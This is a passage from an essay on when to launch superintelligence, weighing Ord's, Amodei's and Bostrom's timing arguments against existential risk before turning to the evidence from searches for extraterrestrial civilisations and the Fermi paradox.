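Ord raises a different problem with the idea that arriving sooner is better. He pictures the future as a curve of how much value humanity produces each year, and asks what happens if progress shifts the whole curve a year earlier.

The answer depends on whether faster progress also brings forward the end of civilisation. Suppose an asteroid will destroy civilisation on a fixed date. Advancing progress by a year then means skipping a year at today's level and gaining a year at the final level, which is presumably much better. If v₀ is the value of a year now and v_τ the value of a year at the end, the gain is v_τ − v₀. Now suppose instead that civilisation ends because someone invents a technology that destroys it. Faster progress brings that invention forward by a year too, so civilisation loses a year at today's level and gains nothing at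 the end, a change of −v₀.

The argument from unused stars assumes that the future will end at a time we can't change, because galaxies recede on a schedule that nothing on Earth can affect. If a human invention will end the future long before the galaxies run out, hurrying gains nothing and k has the wrong sign, because a year's delay adds a year of life. In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) concludes that knowing so little about which kind of ending we face undermines the general case for advancing progress. He suggests working out how progress and extinction are connected, or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

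This seems to conflict with Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who find that speed lowers risk. The models differ on whether advancing progress by a year also removes a year of risk. Ord's simple version compares two histories in which the end comes at the same point in humanity's development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume catastrophe can happen at any time, so people who spend less time at a dangerous level are more likely to get past it. Ord acknowledges that skipping a year of risk could make an advance worthwhile again. In both approaches, the value of speed depends on its effect on risk.

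Ord's calculation also shows why delay matters less relative to extinction when the future is longer. The gain from arriving a year earlier depends on how good the final years are but not on how many years come before them, while the loss from extinction grows with both. If the future lasts a thousand times longer at the same quality, preventing extinction becomes a thousand times more valuable, but a year's head start is worth the same.

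### Who launches if others wait?

The timing model has a single decision-maker, but a developer who waits may let someone else launch first. Amodei considers stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

The model can include this. Using the numbers from the illustration, suppose a careful developer would certainly launch first if it didn't wait, and a less careful rival would launch with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. Waiting a year lowers the careful developer's own launch risk from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent, but does more harm than good if it creates more than about an 8 per cent chance that the rival launches first. The threshold would be far higher if the rival were no more dangerous than the careful developer.

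Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's view that the American laboratories are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months. One company could hardly wait a year on its own, and even all the American companies together could not wait 23 years without an agreement that included China. Amodei proposes working with China on safety while keeping export restrictions on advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

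The danger of losing first place to a rival is a strong argument against a long pause by one side, but not for speed as such, because the danger disappears if everyone slows down together. The argument also doesn't depend on cosmic scale, since a government that fears a rival's AI would have the same reason to hurry in a universe with only one star.

A pause might also never end. A government could ban superintelligence for a decade, and voters or the officials who enforce the ban might then want to keep it. If humanity then never settled space, it would lose nearly all the future value that the total view counts, as it would through extinction. With the illustration's numbers, a planned 23-year wait stops being worthwhile if it has more than about a 7 per cent chance of becoming permanent. For a one-year wait, the limit is just under 1 per cent.

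Those limits are low enough to matter. But they assume that a "permanent" ban would last for ever, and few bans survive even a change of government. If background risk stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, a pause that lasted a century longer than planned would reduce the future's expected value by about 10 per cent. Cosmic expansion would reduce it by less than one part in 50 million over the same century.

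The 0.1 per cent figure for yearly background risk is more a convention in economics than a measurement. Dividing an estimate for the whole century by 100 doesn't give a good yearly figure, because such estimates often include superintelligence and weapons that nobody has invented yet. A pause on superintelligence would also leave today's AI models in use, and Amodei lists bioterrorism among the ways people could misuse AI. If such misuse pushed background risk above about 1.1 per cent a year, the illustration would favour launching at once. People who want a long pause therefore have good reason to want better defences against pandemics and nuclear war too.

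### A wait of 60 to 90 days

AI companies are discussing much shorter delays. Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would make frontier AI companies wait before using a significantly more capable new model to help build its successor. He wants to keep recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI, from running out of control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days.

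If a 90-day wait delayed the settlement of space by a full 90 days, it would put about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe, or less than one galaxy, out of reach. To make up for that, the wait would have to lower existential risk by about one part in 25 billion. It would need to lower risk much more to make up for a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year. That risk comes to about 0.025 per cent over 90 days, so the wait would have to reduce the launch risk by roughly 0.02 percentage points. In the illustration, it reduces the launch risk by about 0.24 points, ten times as much.

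The 90-day wait would probably set companies back by less than 90 days, because they could continue their research with older models. According to The Straits Times, the AI safety organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that rate, a company that gave up all AI help for 90 days would fall about 45 days behind. The delay could be longer with future models that speed up research much more, and Amodei wants the wait for those models.

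Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making future models more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security researchers may still use it. Ord recommends advancing one kind of progress relative to another, and this policy does so on a small scale by giving those researchers the best tool two weeks before their colleagues working on capabilities. Two weeks is probably too short to learn much about a new model. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to competition and pressure from investors.

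Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the delay helped the company move staff into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is some evidence that a company can use a delay well. It doesn't show how far the risk of catastrophe fell, because fixing security flaws is very different from making an AI that reliably does what people want.

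Another part of Amodei's plan comes closer to the rule that the timing model suggests. Parekh describes it as a set of capability thresholds that would block the training or deployment of more powerful models unless safety had improved to match. Unlike a fixed waiting period, this rule would tie the launch to the level of risk, allowing an early launch if safety research went well and requiring a long wait if it went badly. But regulators would have to estimate r, and nobody currently knows how to do that with any precision.

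The waiting period would also apply to every major new model, and forty consecutive waits of 90 days would take almost ten years. At three galaxies a year, about 30 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would move out of reach in that time. A background risk of 0.1 per cent a year over the same period would be equivalent to losing about 200 million galaxies.

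## Is the case for speed stronger if only people alive now count?

A ten-year delay would put about 30 galaxies out of reach. Over the same ten years, roughly 600 million people would die, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. On a person-affecting view, those deaths are the main harm from waiting.

Pummer defends a view of this kind in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*. On his view, whether an act is permissible depends wholly on how it affects particular people. A drowning stranger could object to someone who fails to rescue them, but if someone fails to create a happy person, nobody exists to object.

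This view also counts future people who will exist no matter what we do, but Bostrom observed in 2003 that there are hardly any. An act big enough to shape the future also changes which sperm fertilise which eggs, and so changes who is born. In practice, the view covers people alive today.

### Living to see the galaxies settled

In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom asks what a utilitarian with this view should do. If nobody alive in 2003 would live long enough to use the resources of other stars, sudden extinction that year would have cost each of those six billion people about 40 years of life. Bostrom puts that loss in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be one important cause among several, and the unused stars wouldn't matter.

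If only people alive now count, cosmic-scale benefits start to matter when some of those people might live for millions of years. Bostrom argued that new technology could halt ageing within decades. He thought forecasts of technology fail so often that nobody should put the chance of this below about 1 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of an astronomically large benefit still has an astronomically large expected value.

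It is doubtful that one person could benefit that much. Bostrom concedes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less money. He replies that future technology might turn resources into well-being in new ways, by expanding people's minds and prolonging their lives indefinitely. He also says nobody has shown that the benefits must diminish, though nobody has shown that they would continue either. If they stopped once each person had a star, everyone now alive could be satisfied with less than a tenth of the stars in the Milky Way. On a person-affecting view, the benefits also count only if the mind enjoying them belongs to someone alive today, which is hard to judge after a billion years of enhancement.

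If the benefits do continue, people now alive would lose a great deal in an extinction, but they would lose just as much by dying of old age before settlement begins. Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the two dangers, but he didn't calculate where the balance lies until 2026.

### A risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient faces a small daily risk of death that adds up over time. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk, but success brings many more years in better health. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

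In the paper, Bostrom bases his case for speed on ageing and disease, so it would be the same even if settling space were impossible. He sets aside aliens, the possibility that we live in a simulation, reasoning from one's own existence and other matters that he considers important but calls "arcane". He also leaves the impersonal view, which counts possible future generations, for later work.

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. People now alive can expect about 40 more years on average. Suppose superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, for as long as they lived. They could then expect about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

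(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below about 97 per cent. More generally, if m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after, the condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The acceptable risk is much lower if superintelligence achieves less. It would be 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

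Life expectancy is an average, so it can obscure how likely such a gamble is to kill everyone. It would rise from 40 years to 56 even with a 96 per cent chance that everyone would die on launch day.

### How long should the patient wait?

A patient can also postpone surgery until a better surgeon is available. In Bostrom's timing model, the launch risk shrinks by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying of ordinary causes. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

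p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where r is the rate at which the risk shrinks. Ordinary death plays the part that background risk played in the total-view model, and it is far more common. If the launch risk falls by 10 per cent of itself a year, p* is about 19 per cent, compared with the 1 per cent that the total view gave in the earlier illustration.

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay for many combinations of risk and progress.

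| Launch risk today | Yearly fall in that risk | Best wait | With 3% discounting | With discounting, and life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31 years | 93 years | 44 years |
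| 95% | 50% | 4.8 years | 4.9 years | 4.2 years |

The 31 years in the sixth row corrects a misprint in the paper, which has 14.3. A reader who re-ran the model got 31.4, and the formula gives the same figure.

Discounting means valuing a year of life less the further off it is. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33, and 40 expected years are worth about 18, so the 97 per cent limit drops to 44 per cent. People who discount therefore have less reason to gamble their next few decades on a very long life. But if life after the launch would be far better as well as longer, discounting can give them more reason to gamble, because they want the improvement soon.

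The model overstates the harm of short waits. It gives everyone a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, because that gives an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the people alive. The rate is lower because most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. With 0.75 per cent in the formula, p* falls from 19 per cent to 6 per cent, and the 8-month wait in the table becomes about 11 years. The true figure would be slightly lower, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be many times 8 months.

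Humanity also differs from a single patient because its members face very different risks. By the same formula, an 80-year-old with a 5 per cent chance of dying this year should accept a launch risk of about 32 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so for years they would have no reason to hurry. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. Someone who thinks that 70 years is a full life would give more weight to the young, who haven't had theirs yet, and would wait longer. Bostrom rejects that view because he suspects that extra years seem worth little mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

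### Would the stars change the answer?

In the 2003 argument, people now alive would gain a share of the galaxies, far more than the 1,400 healthy years in the 2026 model. Adding this larger benefit to the model makes little difference to the timing. Even if the benefit to each survivor were infinite, p* would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent, and the 8-month wait would shorten to 5 months.

Someone who dies while waiting loses the same prize as someone who dies in a failed launch, so the size of the prize has almost no effect on the best time to launch. Bostrom likewise observes that the best date hardly changes if quality of life improves 1,000 or 10,000 times rather than by a more modest amount. A larger prize does make it rational to accept a larger risk if the alternative is never launching. But most people who want a delay want a temporary one, and the cosmic prize adds almost nothing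 to the case against them that already exists because of ageing and disease.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's practical suggestion is to move quickly until superintelligence is ready to deploy and then pause briefly before deploying it. This relies on safety research being most productive once the system exists, because researchers can then test it directly and use it to help with their work, instead of having to study weaker systems. Bostrom assumes that during the pause the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for the following year, with slower progress after that. The first 16 months would therefore cut the risk roughly in half.

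In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. If the launch risk today is 50 per cent, the best pause on arrival is 16 months. But if developers could also shorten the five-year wait, they should eliminate it and still pause for 16 months, launching 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would. These results assume discounting, some aversion to risk and a better life after launch.

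Bostrom's rates are illustrative, and nobody knows whether the burst of progress would happen. If safety research needs years of thought more than it needs access to the final system, skipping those years loses work that a later pause can't replace. The plan also requires developers who have raced to the threshold to stop there. Bostrom favours a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, partly because such a pause can't become permanent. Today's leads of a few months might cover the first burst, but not all 16 months.

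Another version of the model replaces the fixed pause with safety tests, so developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 18 months to three years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

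### What people want besides a long life

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation ignores most of what people care about. He suspects that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. His guess is plausible, though neither he nor the paper cites a survey. The paper's moderate allowance for risk aversion comes from health economics, where the choices are about the length of one person's life, not the survival of everyone they know. Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent.

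Jan Kulveit made a similar objection when *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. Kulveit wrote that people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and the paper suggests the two roughly cancel. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had put off.

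That second reply concedes a lot. A person-affecting view can count a living person's wish for humanity to continue without giving any weight to people who don't exist yet. It has to leave that wish out only if it limits people's interests to the length and quality of their own lives.

Even modest concern for later generations makes the best wait much longer. One reader re-ran the model assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes after them. With a 20 per cent launch risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch fell from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent. People in the model have so much to gain that they can make the launch much safer for others and still expect to live for a thousand years.

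How much people care about the distant future is disputed. Another commenter on LessWrong pointed to falling birth rates, weak action on climate change, and a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants didn't regard human extinction as uniquely bad. But someone could care less about future people than about their own family and still give up a tenth of a very long life for those future people.

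Another commenter argued that the rule also looks strange when applied to the past. Suppose that in 1900 someone had offered humanity a drug with a 5 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone. The go/no-go rule implies that people should have taken it. We would then almost certainly not exist, and on a strict person-affecting view that would not have been a loss.

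A superintelligence could also lead to outcomes worse than death. One commenter worried that whoever controls it could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If those lives were as long as the lives people would have after a success, and as bad as those lives would be good, each percentage point of probability of servitude would cancel one of success. The 97 per cent rule holds only if the chance of servitude is zero.

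Häggström dreads the paper reaching policymakers. Kulveit expected people to repeat the surgery comparison and forget the restrictions it depends on, and Bostrom agreed this was plausible. Bostrom also said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct and was working out what one part of a more complicated ethics implies. The paper says its analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

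### Living longer without superintelligence

The surgery comparison also assumes there is no other treatment. In the paper's main tables, people who wait for superintelligence keep dying at today's rate. One LessWrong commenter complained that the paper never estimates the chance that ordinary medical research will slow ageing in the next 20 to 40 years, although such a breakthrough would greatly weaken the case for haste.

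Bostrom calculates how the best pause would change if the death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch. In one scenario where superintelligence is available now, the pause would grow from 16 months to 6.3 years with a 50 per cent launch risk, and from 6.3 years to 18 with an 80 per cent risk. At a lower discount rate, the pauses are longer still. Even an expected breakthrough would matter. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for a much safer launch would involve fewer deaths than waiting ten years does now.

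Others suggested cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If it works, people who die during a delay could still have a long life. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. He agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify waiting longer for superintelligence.

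He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which he takes as a reason to put any pause as late as possible. But a late pause would help only if developers could use such systems for medicine without soon building superintelligence. If they can, someone who cares only about people alive now could favour rapid progress in medical AI and a long delay for superintelligence.

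## What does the empty sky tell us about other civilisations?

We can estimate how many galaxies or lives we would lose by delaying superintelligence even if we don't know whether other civilisations exist. The remaining cosmic arguments all depend on whether they do. The main evidence is that astronomers have searched for more than sixty years and found nothing, and its strength depends on what their searches could have detected.

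### Listening for radio signals

*A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, 2026) looked for unexplained radio emission from stars within about 330 light years, using a survey that has scanned most of the sky several times since 2017. It found 51 radio sources that matched a star's position. All but one of those stars were already known to emit radio waves naturally, and the remaining source turned out not to come from the star it matched.

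This search would have missed a civilisation like ours. Croft calculates that the survey could detect Earth's radio leakage only within about a quarter of a light year, and the nearest star is more than four light years away. At a typical star in the sample, a transmitter broadcasting in all directions would have needed about 8 × 10¹⁷ watts to be detected, some 40,000 times the power humanity uses. The survey should have detected a steady 60-megawatt beam aimed at Earth from any of these stars, roughly the output of a small power station, but only if the sender used the right frequencies and spread the signal over many channels. The software would probably have discarded a signal in a single channel as interference.

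Other searches look for such narrow signals and can detect much weaker ones. The largest programme, Breakthrough Listen, pointed its telescopes at only about 1,300 nearby stars in its best-known survey, but *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) estimates that about 6.2 million more lay in the background. It concludes that at most one star system in 100,000 within about 8,000 light years has a powerful narrow-band transmitter that is on nearly all the time.

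According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a systematic search of the galaxy would mean monitoring all 1.8 billion stars in the largest catalogue, at every wavelength, all the time. Even that catalogue contains less than 2 per cent of the Milky Way's stars.

### Looking for waste heat

A civilisation that doesn't want to communicate still gives off heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that if a civilisation surrounded its star with solar collectors, a structure now called a Dyson sphere, the collectors would glow in the infrared.

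A search called Project Hephaistos checked about five million stars within 1,000 light years and in 2024 reported seven with excess infrared light, a possible sign of a Dyson sphere. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) mentions three later candidates. In *Project Hephaistos* (2026), Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues observed two of the original seven with the James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases, the extra infrared came from a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from the star, too close for the older telescope used in the search to separate the two. A Dyson sphere at the right temperature would have appeared at least a hundred times smaller than that gap. In most of the seven, the infrared light is also slightly off-centre from the star, which suggests the same explanation.

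Astronomers search whole galaxies for waste heat from much larger civilisations. If they examine N galaxies and find nothing, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true share of galaxies with such a civilisation is below about 3/N, because a larger share would nearly always have produced at least one find. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, applied this rule to 19,617 galaxies and concluded that at most about one in 6,000 could contain a civilisation that turns a fifth or more of its galaxy's starlight into heat at around room temperature.

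In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) point out that this method sets an upper limit on each galaxy's waste heat but can't detect the waste heat itself. A galaxy full of industry would get a high limit. Huang and colleagues also left out galaxies whose infrared colours suggested an active black hole or a burst of star formation, and an industrial galaxy might have similar colours.

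Curtis and colleagues instead modelled the stars, dust and black hole of each galaxy separately, using its brightness in 24 bands from ultraviolet to infrared. To test the method, they added artificial waste heat to the data and tried to detect it. In galaxies that form few new stars, they could detect a civilisation using as little as 4 or 5 per cent of the starlight. They found no sign of one in any of 129 galaxies, which implies that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies contain one using a quarter of the starlight. Their sample is small, but an earlier search, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), covered about 100,000 objects and found no galaxy with more than 85 per cent of its starlight converted into waste heat.

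Galaxy-wide industry therefore seems to be rare in our part of the universe. But a civilisation that had enclosed a million stars would use only about a hundred-thousandth of its galaxy's starlight, too little for any of these searches to detect.

### Why are they not here?

Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 argued that because there are no self-copying probes here, probably nobody in our galaxy has ever launched any. Their argument doesn't depend on how sensitive telescopes are. Rocky planets existed at least 11 billion years ago, so some civilisations could have had a head start of billions of years on us. Each probe would need to reach only one new star and build more than one successor for the number of probes to grow exponentially. A single launch would have been enough, and the probes would have kept spreading even if their makers had died out.

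Tipler went further and concluded that extraterrestrial intelligence doesn't exist. That conclusion also depends on the premise that any technological civilisation would eventually launch such probes. Otherwise, the galaxy could contain many civilisations that never did.

The evidence for an empty sky is also weaker than it sounds. We can be confident that no probes have dismantled the planets, but much less confident that none ever passed through the solar system. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, calls the search for traces of probes near Earth "much-neglected". Ellery thinks it would be hard to tell asteroids mined by a probe from ones altered by natural processes, and suggests checking the Moon for unusual isotope ratios left by nuclear reactors.

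### Kipping's extension to the whole universe

If probes can cross a galaxy in a cosmically short time, they might also cross the space between galaxies. Kipping calculates how much of the universe they would have overrun by now. The model has only three inputs: how often a galaxy launches a self-copying swarm, how fast the swarm spreads, and the earliest date anyone could have launched one. Kipping assumes that a swarm never stops and that no new observers arise in a galaxy it has overrun.

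Pick any galaxy. It is untouched today only if nobody in it has launched a swarm and no swarm from elsewhere has had time to arrive. Let X be the average number of launches that would have overrun a given galaxy by now. If launches happen at random, the chance that a galaxy has escaped them all is e^(−X), so the share of galaxies overrun is

f = 1 − e^(−X).

Launches inside the galaxy add λT to X, where λ is the number of launches per galaxy per year and T is the number of years since launches became possible. Launches elsewhere count only if they happened close enough. By today, a swarm that set out at time s has covered a distance, measured on today's map, of

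d(s) = u ∫ dt / a(t), taken from s to now.

This is the integral that gave the size of the reachable universe, with the swarm's speed u in place of the speed of light and the past in place of the future. With n galaxies per unit of volume, the total is

X = λT + λn ∫ (4π/3) d(s)³ ds,

where the second integral adds up all possible launch dates.

Kipping considers two dates for the earliest launch. The cautious one is 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, which allows 4.5 billion years, the time Earth took to produce us, from when the oldest known rocky planets formed. The other is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, which assumes that suitable planets existed almost from the start.

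| Speed of the swarm | Earliest launch after the Big Bang | Half of all galaxies are overrun by now if a launch has happened in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 in 240,000 galaxies |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a million galaxies |
| Almost light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a billion galaxies |

If one galaxy in a million had launched a swarm, or about one star in 10¹⁷, swarms would have overrun half of all galaxies. Ten times as many launches would have raised that to 99.9 per cent. The volume a swarm covers grows with the cube of its speed, so swarms ten times faster would need only a thousandth as many launches to overrun the same share.

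Kipping's result is a strong objection to the idea that civilisations are common and even a tiny share of them launch unstoppable probes. But it doesn't show that nobody has ever launched one. If probes had overrun half of all galaxies, ours could still be in the untouched half. The waste-heat searches don't rule this out, even if overrun galaxies glow. With one launch per million galaxies, launch sites would be about 1.5 billion light years apart on average. Most of the galaxies that Huang and colleagues studied are within 400 million light years, so those could all lie in the same untouched region.

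### Why SSA and SIA disagree about the gaps

In a large enough universe, some gaps will remain even after swarms have overrun 99.999 per cent of it. Observers like us can arise only in those gaps, so we should expect to find ourselves in one. As Kipping explains, under SSA our existence in an untouched galaxy is therefore almost no evidence of how full the universe is.

Under SIA, the number of observers in our situation matters. If launches are rare because civilisations are rare, there are few such observers. If launches are common, swarms have taken nearly all the places where observers could have arisen. Kipping assumes that civilisations arise in proportion to launches, so the number of observers in untouched galaxies is proportional to

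λ × e^(−Bλ),

where B combines the speed, the time available and the density of galaxies. This is largest when Bλ = 1, which means that swarms have overrun about 63 per cent of the universe.

If someone starts out thinking every order of magnitude for the launch rate is equally likely, they should expect a universe either almost empty of swarms or almost full of them, because most of those rates produce one or the other. SSA leaves that expectation unchanged. With Kipping's formula, SIA instead makes every value of f between 0 and 100 per cent equally likely, so there is an even chance that swarms have already taken more than half of all galaxies. Kipping warns that the model leaves out future observers, which a full treatment would have to include.

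### Ways around the argument

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that sensible civilisations would either avoid building self-copying probes, which could endanger everyone, or build other probes to hunt them. Kipping cites later work by Duncan Forgan, which found that hunter probes would not generally reduce the number of self-copying probes much. Civilisations might also have other reasons not to expand. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, describes Sergey Popov's proposal that civilisations will hand their largest decisions to AI, which will see no point in expanding for prestige or romance.

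Any explanation of this kind has to hold for nearly every civilisation. By Kipping's figures, one exception per million galaxies is enough for slow swarms to overrun half the universe. A preference for staying at home might explain why most civilisations don't spread, but it would have to be remarkably uniform to explain why none has. Such uniformity is much more plausible if there have only ever been a few civilisations.

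Geoffrey Landis suggested in 1998 that settlement might spread unevenly through the galaxy if ships can reach only nearby stars and some colonies never send out ships of their own. If enough colonies stop, large regions stay empty, and we could live in one. The idea works best for biological settlers, who need a habitable planet. Kipping points out that machines would find many more places suitable.

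Expansion might also be hard to detect. Ivliev agrees that a civilisation with self-sustaining industry in space would find it worthwhile to spread, to learn and to protect itself against disaster. But it could do so with small probes instead of surrounding stars with collectors. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed needs about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, and one launch a year for 10,000 years would cover every star within 100 light years. If each probe then built only two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years, none of which our infrared searches would detect.

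Ivliev still concludes that probably no old civilisation of this kind has arisen near enough to reach us, because we have found none of its probes. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, because if the probes are small and discreet, and hardly anyone has looked for them, not having found one is weak evidence that they aren't here. Quiet expansion makes the Hart-Tipler argument less conclusive, whatever the idea's original purpose.

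### Should we have expected anyone at all?

The usual reason to expect other civilisations is the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961. It estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the share of suitable planets where life begins, and how long a civilisation stays detectable. Astronomers can measure some of these factors, but nobody knows the others even roughly. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from treating a single best guess for each factor as a known value.

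To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the Milky Way has 10 billion planets suited to life. For a planet to host a detectable civilisation, life has to begin, become intelligent and develop lasting technology. If each step has a probability of 1 in 1,000, we should expect ten civilisations. The chance of there being none is then about 1 in 22,000, so an empty galaxy would be puzzling.

Now suppose we don't know the three probabilities. Each is equally likely to be close to 1, 1 in 1,000, or 1 in a million. The middle value hasn't changed, but there are now 27 combinations.

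| Expected number of civilisations | Combinations out of 27 |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 |
| 10 million | 3 |
| 10,000 | 6 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.00001 | 3 |
| 0.00000001 | 1 |

In ten of the 27 combinations, the galaxy is almost certainly empty, so the chance of an empty galaxy is about 37 per cent. The average number of civilisations is about 370 million, but nearly all of that comes from the one combination in which every step is easy. The average therefore makes an empty sky seem much less likely than it is.

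Searches that find nothing make a crowded galaxy less likely. If astronomers could rule out 10,000 or more civilisations in the galaxy, the chance that it is empty would rise from 37 to 58 per cent.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord did this with ranges taken from the scientific literature and from models of how life might begin. Some of their ranges cover many orders of magnitude. After taking the silent sky into account, they put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 53 to 99.6 per cent, and in the observable universe at 39 to 85 per cent. The result depends heavily on allowing for the possibility that life almost never begins. Life's quick appearance on Earth is only weak evidence that it begins easily, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where life had begun, and perhaps only on one where it began early enough for intelligence to follow.

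SIA is a more serious problem for this solution. In the example, it further weights each combination in proportion to the number of civilisations it produces. Among the 17 combinations that remain after the search, those with ten civilisations get a thousand times as much weight as those with 0.01, and the chance of an empty galaxy falls from 58 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Anyone who accepts SIA therefore needs another explanation for the silence, such as quiet neighbours or swarms that haven't reached us yet.

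### How likely was a signal by now?

Even if the galaxy contains other civilisations, we may have had little chance of hearing from one. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) estimates the probability that a signal would have reached Earth during the roughly 65 years that we could have received it.

In one model, every habitable planet starts without life and can pass through primitive life and intelligent life to a "Space Age", in which it sends and receives signals. It may also fall back at each stage. We could have heard a civilisation 300 light years away only if it was transmitting about 300 years before some moment in our 65 years of listening.

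In their main example, each planet has roughly Earth's history, a fifth of all stars host a habitable planet, and a Space Age lasts 1,000 years on average. They assume that signals can be detected from up to 500 light years away, a range that includes about two million stars, which makes the probability of contact by now 23 per cent. With a range of 300 light years, the probability is 5.5 per cent.

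These figures are very sensitive to the assumptions. When Spahn and Teufl made it ten times less likely that an intelligent or Space Age civilisation would fall back to primitive life, their upper limit on the probability of contact rose to 100 per cent, because a civilisation that went silent would nearly always recover and transmit again. Shortening the average Space Age to 100 years brought the limit back down to 43 per cent.

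They therefore varied the share of stars with habitable planets and ran the model with 100,000 random sets of assumptions for each share. Even when the share was 60 per cent, the median probability of contact was below 42 per cent. It was below 6 per cent when civilisations took about as long to appear as ours did. They conclude that we should expect silence in those cases.

That is a good explanation for why we haven't heard anything, but it doesn't answer Hart and Tipler. In the model, no civilisation leaves home, and the average Space Age never exceeds 10,000 years. A civilisation that launched self-copying probes could fall silent soon afterwards, and its probes would still have had billions of years to get here.

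### What the arguments about AI can assume

The evidence rules out the possibility that many nearby galaxies run on captured starlight. It is also fairly good evidence that nobody has ever filled the Milky Way with machines that use up everything they find. Any argument about AI that depends on either being common has a serious problem.

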